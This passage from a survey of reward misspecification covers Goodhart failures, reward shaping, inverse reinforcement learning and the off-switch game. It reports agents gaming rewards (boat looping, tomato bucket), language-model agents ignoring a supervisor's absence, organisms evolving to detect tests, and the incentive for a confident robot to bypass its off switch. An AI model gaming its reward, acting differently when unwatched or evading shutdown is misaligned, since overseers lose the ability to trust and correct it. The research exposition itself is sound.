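With B₁ = B₂ = 10 and k = 0.5, the employer should pay a bonus of 5 per unit of measured work, half of what that work is worth. If the unmeasured task is worth 20 per unit, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth more than 20, the best bonus is negative, so the employer would want to discourage measured work. If the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, a positive bonus should be smaller still.

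In an extreme case, a bonus can eliminate all the value of a worker's output. A worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and the value of the result is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. An even split gives √(5 × 5) = 5. If the employer pays by the hour for the first task alone, a worker who cares only about pay spends all ten hours on it, and the value is √(10 × 0) = 0. Under a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and can follow a request to divide the hours evenly. Holmström and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is better than any bonus when work is worthless without the unmeasured task and the worker finds both tasks equally tiring.

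Smaller shifts do less damage. Splitting the time into six hours and four gives a value of 4.9, and even a split of nine and one gives 3. Weak incentives can therefore be worth having if they also lead people to work more. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest putting the measurable tasks in one job and the others in another, so that strong incentives for the first job don't draw effort away from the other tasks.

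The fixed wage works because people will do some things without a bonus. An agent that learns only from reward has nothing to learn from if neither task earns any. But the model's central problem, an objective that leaves out something valuable, also appears in proofs about AI from 2020 onwards.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern did not say exactly how a measure stops working when it is used as a target. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms, with examples from basketball. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple models of each.

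*Regressional* failure occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for luck or other ordinary errors that raised it. Height helps in basketball, but a randomly chosen seven-footer would probably be worse than the best player, who may be much shorter.

Suppose a candidate's score M is their true value G plus an independent error e, and that G and e both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate scores 4. Since G and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, their averages among candidates with this score must be equal:

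average of G given M = 4 is equal to average of e given M = 4

The two averages add up to 4, so each is 2. On average, the candidate is worth only half their score. With other variances, the formula is

average of G given M = M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of e)

If the error had a variance of 3, a score of 4 would mean an average value of 1.

An employer who takes scores at face value will be disappointed, because a candidate who scores 6 is worth only 3 on average. But that candidate is still worth more on average than one who scores 4. With regressional error of this kind, selecting for higher scores always raises the true value, though by less than the scores suggest. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can change when the errors have much heavier tails than the true values.

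*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right amount by which to discount each score. When all scores are equally reliable, the discount corrects the forecast but doesn't change which candidate is chosen. When some scores are noisier than others, it can also change the choice. For example, if true values and errors are normally distributed, and true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected value of 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 3 implies an expected value of only 1.

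*Extremal* failure happens when very high scores come from conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. The cleaning robot's first reward fails this way once the robot finds the tipping loop. *Embedded Agency* notes that such failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system grows more powerful.

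*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. In Garrabrant's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall and takes up basketball. Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example in 2017, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a plausible one. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better.

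*Adversarial* failure occurs when someone with their own goals exploits the measure. If a team selects by height, aspiring players may lie about how tall they are. The contractors in Texarkana are a real example. Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret from the people it applies to, but doubts this would work against a superintelligent adversary.

The mechanisms can occur together, and the boundaries between them are debatable. Garrabrant calls adversarial failure the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Goodhart's account fits the causal kind at least as well, because the banks were competing for business under new rules, not trying to mislead the Bank about the money supply. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that regressional error doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The worked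 example supports the second objection, because each extra point of score adds half a point of true value at every level, so no regularity collapses.

### Proxy failure in markets, brains and animals

John, Caldwell and colleagues proposed a single account of all these cases in *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (2023). They argue that whenever a system rewards or selects on an imperfect proxy for its goal, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. In one of their examples, officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, and residents responded by breeding rats. They find the same pattern in animals that choose mates by conspicuous ornaments, and in brains, where dopamine signals serve as a proxy for what is good for the animal.

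Their claim is more careful than Strathern's slogan, since they treat proxy failure as often partial and discuss what limits it. The journal published replies alongside the article. In one, *Dynamic Diversity Is the Answer to Proxy Failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues argued that a varied and changing population of agents can keep the problem in check.

The biological cases are also harder to judge than the human ones. The officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats, so it was clear that the bounty had failed. Because nobody set a goal for the peahen, a biologist has to decide what purpose her preference for long tails serves before calling the result a failure.

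## Rewards written by hand, from 1998

A reward that matches the intended objective exactly often arrives too rarely to learn from. Suppose the cleaning robot gets 1 point when the last piece of dirt leaves the floor and nothing before then. If that takes 50 correct choices in a row from six possible actions, a robot that acts at random will succeed about once in 10³⁹ attempts. Until it does, every attempt scores 0, so the learning algorithm can't tell which choices were better. A reward like this is called *sparse*. Designers usually respond by adding smaller rewards for signs of progress, which is called *reward shaping*. Well-chosen rewards speed up learning, but each one is also a new proxy that the agent may exploit.

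### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

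On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, the bicycle gets 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres farther away. The agent receives a bonus for moving closer but no penalty for moving away, so it can collect 40 metres' worth of reward on every lap without ever reaching the goal.

The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move between positions and earns 100 for the final move into the goal. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a forward move earns 2 points and a backward move still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. Without discounting, the agent can earn more than any fixed prize at the goal by repeating this. If each backward move loses a further 3 points, the round trip loses 2 points,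 as it did without the bonus.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

The repair works in general. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, had the designer give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. For each move from s to a next state s′, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

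F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. The proof adds up the discounted bonuses over a run. For three steps,

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂

= [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)]

= γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, so after T steps the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, the first term shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the first term is zero because the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0. In both cases, shaping changes the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

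The bicycle's bonus is not a difference in potential. Without discounting, differences in potential add up to zero around any closed loop. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) proves that a bonus given only for approach has a positive total around every loop where the potential varies.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of change is safe in every environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that this does not mean all useful hints must come from a potential. Other bonuses can be harmless in particular environments. For instance, if the bicycle could only move towards the goal, it could not collect the bonus twice for the same stretch of road.

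The theorem allows any potential, but some help more than others. In one of the grids that Ng and colleagues used, a move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. An agent eight cells from the goal therefore needs roughly 8/0.8 = 10 moves, and since each move has a reward of −1, a sensible potential for that cell is −10. The ideal potential is the highest expected return available from each state. Then the best action in every state has a long-run value of 0 and any worse action has a negative value, which makes learning easy, though a designer who already knew these values would have little need for the agent to learn. Bahrpeyma describes a related 2003 result by Wiewiora that, for simple learners that keep a table of estimated values, shaping is equivalent to starting the table at Φ instead of at zero.

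### The same objective, but different learning

Under the theorem, potential-based hints don't change which policy is best for the reward the designer wrote down, whether or not that reward is the right one. If the cleaning robot gets 1 point per collection, the tipping loop is still the best policy after the hints are added. Good hints might even help the robot find the loop sooner.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how learning will go. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents on small grids where a line of lava with a single gap separated the start from the goal. The agents saw only the cells around them. The table gives average results over ten runs for each reward, with a seven-by-seven-cell view.

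| Reward during training | Final success rate | Early training runs that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 76% | 23% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53% |
| Potential from shortest path around the lava | 93% | 29% |
| Bonus for approach alone | 0% | 8% |

The approach bonus failed in all 20 of its runs, ten with lava and ten with a wall in its place. Its agents moved in loops, as the bicycle had. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn a discounted total of about 2, while the task's own reward for reaching the goal was less than 1.

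The early deaths happened because stepping into lava could earn a larger bonus than stepping towards the goal. The potential was the negative of the distance to the goal, and the theorem requires it to be 0 wherever a run ends. Lava ends the run, so stepping into it raised the potential from a negative value to 0. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal received a bonus of 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or arrives, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent early in training responds to single steps, and many more of these agents died.

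Shortest-path hints did worse in the version with a wall when the agents could see only five by five cells. Three of ten agents never learned the task with hints, though all ten learned it without them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether the cause was a small bonus that the formula gives even for standing still, but reversing the bonus did not solve the problem, and they leave the cause open.

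### From anecdotes to a research problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, describes five kinds of accident risk that researchers could study with existing systems: reward hacking, harmful side effects, limited supervision, unsafe exploration and failure in unfamiliar conditions. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. If it gets its reward only for cleaning, it might knock over a vase on its way, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce the reward.

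Within months, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

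Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. That explains the circling, but the case differs from the bicycle because Randløv and Alstrøm had a goal and added a bad hint, while OpenAI trained on the game's score, which contained no separate reward for finishing. Potential-based hints would have preserved whatever policy earned the highest score, so the designers first needed a reward for the race itself.

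Researchers then began to collect such cases. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, gathers first-hand accounts from people who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would learn to walk, but got tall, stiff ones that fell over. In another, Charles Ofria tested digital organisms in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced too fast. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop reproducing during the test.

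Victoria Krakovna started a public list of similar behaviour in 2018. It covers behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", a phrase quoted in an article on the video game website Kotaku. The article also describes a program by the computer scientist Tom Murphy that was designed to raise its score in Nintendo games. It played Tetris by dropping pieces at random as quickly as possible, without arranging them to clear lines.

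These lists show that the problem occurs across many algorithms and tasks. They can't show how common it is, because people submit the surprising cases and have no reason to report a reward that worked.

### When the agent can reach the score

Some agents can tamper with the score itself, rather than exploit a flaw in it as the boat did. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, includes a garden of tomato plants. The agent's reward depends on how many plants appear to be watered, and the agent can either water them or use a bucket that makes them all look watered.

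Tom Everitt and colleagues had given a mathematical model of such cases earlier that year, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Each state s has a true reward r(s), but the agent receives

observed reward = C(s, r(s))

where C is a *corruption function* that can distort the true reward differently in each state. In most of the garden, C changes nothing. Under the bucket, the true reward may be 0 while the observed reward is at its maximum. A broken sensor and deliberate tampering fit the same equation, since the agent only ever receives the observed reward.

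A small example shows why experience alone cannot solve this. States A and B both give an observed reward of 1. In one possible world, A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0, and in the other the values are reversed. An agent receives the same observed rewards in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both. If it spends 70% of its time in A, its true average reward is 0.7 in the first world and 0.3 in the second. No policy can guarantee a true average above 0.5. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that no learning method can guarantee good results without assumptions about where corruption can occur.

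The solution is to get information about a state from outside it. A gardener outside can report that the plants are dry even if they look wet from under the bucket. This helps only if the agent can't corrupt the gardener's report too.

### More capable agents, less of what was wanted

Most early examples came from a single agent and a single reward, so they didn't show how the problem changed as agents improved. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID-19 policy, managing blood glucose and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they wrote a true reward and at least one flawed proxy, nine proxies in all. They trained agents on the proxies and varied the size of the network, the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions and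 how clearly it could observe its surroundings.

They describe three ways to get a reward wrong, which traffic illustrates well:

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Misweighting | The reward includes both travel time and emissions but gives emissions too little weight |
| Ontological error | The reward measures average speed as a substitute for travel time |
| Wrong scope | The reward covers motorways only, so congestion can move to local streets |

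In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The proxy was average speed, while the true reward depended on average travel time. Smaller networks let their cars merge, but larger ones learned to stop them before merging, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving quickly. For example, suppose that ten cars all travel at 25 metres per second if one of them merges. If that car stops instead, the other nine travel at 30, so the average speed rises to 27 while the stopped car's travel time keeps growing.

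With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those, the true reward dropped abruptly once agents passed some level of ability, so a designer who had tested only weaker agents would have had no warning. The other four proxies showed no such divergence over the range tested. Pan and colleagues could see the drops because they had written down the true reward, which designers outside a simulation usually can't do.

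### How designers choose their rewards

In practice, a designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches what it does and adjusts the numbers. Serena Booth, Brad Knox and colleagues studied this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 92% reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were suboptimal.

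Their experiments found that designers can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm. A designer keeps the version that works best with the algorithm at hand, but another algorithm, or the same one with different settings, may do better with a different reward. They also watched experts at work, many of whom judged each action by how good it looked on its own. The learning algorithm maximizes the total reward, so scores that each look sensible can still favour the wrong behaviour, as with the cleaning robot's reward of 1 per collection.

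Knox and colleagues had already examined published rewards for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They applied eight simple checks and found flaws in nearly every reward. One check compares a successful trip, a crash and a car that stays parked. Say these earn 100, −50 and 0. If p is the chance of a successful trip, driving beats staying parked whenever

100p − 50(1 − p) > 0

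which holds for any p above one third. This reward would favour a car that crashed on six trips out of ten over one that never left the garage. The designer may never have chosen that trade-off, but the three numbers imply it.

Discounting can cause misalignment even when the reward is right. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox treats it as a separate source of misalignment from shaping and trial-and-error design. With γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away counts for only 0.7% of its stated size, so an agent may accept a distant crash for a small gain now.

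Language models can now do some of the trial and error. They write a reward function as computer code, see how training turns out and revise it. Combined with human feedback and a second model that judges the driving, this method has produced agents for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 that compete with a champion-level predecessor. Bahrpeyma points out that the shaping theorem does not cover such rewards, since they replace the original reward instead of adding to it. The designer must still check the result against the intended objective. (Another approach treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, so that the agent need not take it literally.)

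### The gridworlds with language models

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt the 2017 gridworlds for agents that read the grid as text and choose a move. Five of the nine environments have both an observed reward and a hidden score for what the designers intended. The prompts listed the available moves but did not describe the goal or the reward.

Four language models from 2025 played the grids without any training on them. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile where the agent loses points only while a supervisor is watching. All four models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was watching, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28 on the observed reward and 13 on the hidden score. In Boat Race, a small-scale relative of CoastRunners, the agent is meant to complete laps but gets points for crossing arrows in the right direction. GPT-5-mini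 got stuck stepping on and off one arrow, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned close to the maximum hidden score.

A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. The same Qwen model did well on a test of whether agents avoid being switched off, but only because it treated the off switch as an object to collect and walked into it.

Nobody told the models the goal, so some of their failures may have come from confusion. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling another Qwen model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, while the Thinking model scored 48 without the instruction. They conclude that the missing instruction was not the main problem, but for this model, adding it closed more than half of the gap with the Thinking model.

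The training experiments are stronger evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both the observed reward and the hidden score. After training, the two largest models moved back and forth over one arrow in Boat Race, which earned them about 22 on the observed reward and about 0 on the hidden score.

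Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models are competent enough to find a rewarding habit at once, and training reinforces it before they ever try a lap. The small difference in reward may also have kept the trained models from switching, since the Thinking model's laps earned an observed reward of 24, compared with 22 from the loop. Çağatan and Zhao tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and rewarding randomness in their outputs, but none of these broke the habit. The exploration prompts only delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor, and a stronger reward for randomness made the outputs incoherent.

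Model size had a more mixed effect here than in the work by Pan and colleagues. In Absent Supervisor, successful runs of the 7-billion-parameter model reached about 25 on the observed reward and 10 on the hidden score. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both measures, but the gap between observed reward and hidden score stayed at about 15 points.

These grids are far simpler than the work people give language-model agents, such as coding, where cheating on tests has become a problem. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) keeps the reward structure of five gridworlds but replaces the moves with choices in office tasks. The counterpart of Boat Race is a help desk where the agent can game the measure of resolved tickets. In another task, the agent has to migrate a database. It can make a backup and then alter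 the structure step by step, or it can replace the structure irreversibly.

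## Inferring the reward from human behaviour, from 2000

Designers who cannot write down a good reward may still be able to show what they want. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* takes a policy, assumes it is the best one, and looks for a reward function that would make it so, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy for a given reward function.

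### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a robot watches a person walk from the hall to the kitchen and stay there. At each step the person can stay put or change rooms, and receives an unknown reward of x in the hall or y in the kitchen. The long-run value of being in each room is

V(kitchen) = y + γy + γ²y + … = y/(1 − γ)

V(hall) = x + γy/(1 − γ)

The reward for the current room is the same whatever the person does next, so the best choice leads to the room with the higher value. The person's behaviour is therefore optimal whenever V(kitchen) ≥ V(hall), which simplifies to y ≥ x. Oh derives the general condition in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

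Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall fit the person's behaviour, but so do 1,000 and 999, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because all policies then have the same return. Lecture slides by Martin describe an early remedy: choose the reward that makes the gap between the best and second-best actions as large as possible. In this example, the gap is γ(y − x). If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the method picks 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. This is a sensible guess, but 1 and 0.5 would fit the person's behaviour equally well.

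Later methods assume that people make mistakes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common model called *Boltzmann rationality*, in which

probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. With β = 1, a person who gains 2 points by moving to the kitchen moves there 88% of the time. If the reward were zero everywhere, they would move there 50% of the time. Ten moves to the kitchen in ten opportunities are almost 300 times as likely under the first reward as under the second. Bayesian methods start with a probability for each candidate reward and update it using these likelihoods.

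For imitation, the remaining ambiguity may not matter. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent on each kind of road, then two policies with the same expected feature totals have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

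### What more data can settle

Even with unlimited data and a correct model of a noisy expert, behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential, a standard result stated in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Designers use the same potentials for safe reward shaping. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward does not change behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour whether someone has added it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of states and actions. Behaviour also gives no information about rewards in situations that the person has no chance of reaching.

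Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity is harmless for the standard models of behaviour as long as the robot uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. They can't guarantee this for a new environment. Say a person always presses the red button on a drinks machine and always gets coffee. A reward for pressing red and a reward for getting coffee fit this behaviour equally well. On a machine where the red button gives tea, a robot with the first reward would still press red, while a robot with the second would press the button for coffee.

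Different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), showed that observing behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can resolve this ambiguity. The problem is harder when several agents respond to one another. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims only to find a reward that leads to roughly the same strategic behaviour as the true one, and shows that observing a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for that.

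### Mistakes and preferences look alike

All these results assume that the robot knows how people turn their preferences into actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, the process, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. The robot sees only the behaviour, p(R).

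Someone who eats cake every evening may like cake and choose well, hate cake and reliably choose the worst option, or have no preference and eat cake out of habit. These explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation cannot separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. A robot that makes no assumptions about the planner cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

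Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra characters, so "likes cake, chooses well" and "hates cake, chooses badly" are about equally simple. Explanations such as pure habit are close to the simplest possible, because they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an accurate account of someone's biases would have to be longer, and they support this with evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as rational. The sign reversal is a problem even if the conjecture is wrong.

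They propose building in *normative assumptions*, or beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. People seem to share such assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. A designer could assume, for instance, that people are usually close to rational. The theorem then no longer applies, but the robot's conclusions depend on how accurate the assumption is.

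Inferred rewards can depend heavily on the assumptions used to infer them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the standard models tolerate any error in β, but that even a tiny error in the discount factor, or in how actions lead to new states, can produce a reward that ranks policies very differently from the true one.

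To see how, suppose a person discounts with γ = 0.98 and the robot assumes 0.99. By the robot's model, it can add 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to any reward that fits without making the fit worse. But if it then plans with the correct factor, the addition is no longer harmless:

0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is a proper potential term for γ = 0.98 and doesn't change the best policy. The rest is an extra reward. If Φ is 1,000 in one room and 0 elsewhere, the robot gets 10 points for every step that ends in that room, which would outweigh ordinary rewards of about 1.

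An algorithm that favoured small rewards would be unlikely to choose a potential of 1,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the restricted set includes the true reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors but better models reduced them. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but they do not show that inference usually fails. They still matter in practice because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, and many people do not discount by a constant factor.

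### Treating a written reward as evidence

Writing a reward function is also human behaviour, and a robot can learn from it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it is given as evidence about the intended one, and interpret it in light of the environments the designer had in mind.

They write the reward for a route ξ as w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) counts features, such as the cells of each terrain on the route, and w gives the reward for each. The designer wants w\* but writes a proxy w̃ while thinking of a training environment M. The model assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that would work well there:

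P(w̃ | w\*, M) ∝ exp(β × E[w\* · φ(ξ)])

The average E is over the routes that a robot would take in M if it followed w̃. The proxy determines the route, and the intended reward determines how good that route is. A higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible intended reward:

P(w\* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M) × P(w\*)

In the paper's main example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so she says nothing about lava. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, β = 1, and Alice can choose between two proxies. One penalizes grass and leads to a route of ten steps on dirt. The other ignores grass and leads to a route of six steps, three of them on grass.

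If each grass cell lowers Alice's true reward by an extra 3 points, the two routes are worth −10 and −15 to her, and she chooses the proxy that penalizes grass with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%. If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −10 and −6, and she chooses that proxy with probability 1.8%. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, her choosing it makes it about 98% likely that she minds grass.

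Neither route crosses lava, so these probabilities are the same whether Alice fears lava, likes it or doesn't care. The proxy gives no evidence about lava, and the robot keeps whatever uncertainty it started with. Now it meets a map where the direct route takes six steps and crosses two lava cells, while a detour takes ten steps on dirt. Suppose three values for lava are equally likely:

| Extra reward per lava cell | Direct route | Detour |
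|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself make the robot cautious, because a robot that maximizes the average reward over its beliefs still drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from its beliefs, which leads it to take the detour.

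They tested this on simulated maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. A robot that took its proxy literally often drove into lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it reliably when the terrain types were available as separate features. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but different ones for lava, and when the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and had no feature for lava. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and based the proxy on those labels. The robot then had to find rewards on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned from the labels, which made it harder to work out how uncertain it should be.

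Planning for the worst case would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, and it helps only if the possible rewards include one close to the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops a related idea, in which the system proposes new environments, the designer writes a proxy that suits them, and the system combines the evidence from all the environments so far. For example, a map with lava would prompt Alice to specify how the robot should treat lava.

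### Teaching and learning as a game

In standard inverse reinforcement learning, the robot only observes the person. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with this approach. First, a robot that watches someone fetch coffee should not adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Second, a person who just makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because a good teacher would also show where the spare supplies are.

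They modelled the situation as a game, now usually called an *assistance game*. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a separate reward for teaching or learning.

In their example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer that θ is below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items and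 gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Making one of each is the better lesson for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. This is a problem for robots that assume they are watching an expert, because experienced users will have good reason to behave differently. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards, demonstrations designed to teach led the robot to better policies than expert demonstrations did.

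### The off-switch game

An assistance game can also give a robot a reason to let someone stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action but is unsure of its value, U, to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

A person who knows U and never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of max(U, 0), which can't be less than the value of acting or of switching off. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while waiting is worth 6 because the person blocks the action whenever U is −10.

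Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e. Waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e, so it beats acting only if e is below 40%, the chance that the action is bad. With these symmetrical payoffs, a robot that considers the action more likely good than bad defers only if e is below its estimate of the chance that the action is bad. If it is 95% confident that the action is good, e must be below 5%. If it is 100% confident, any chance of human error makes it bypass the switch.

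Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² × S − |μ| × P(the person overrules the robot's best guess)

S is the average increase in the chance that the person allows the action for each extra point of U. It is high when the person's decisions track what is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and covers any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model people with limited rationality and again find that a system will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

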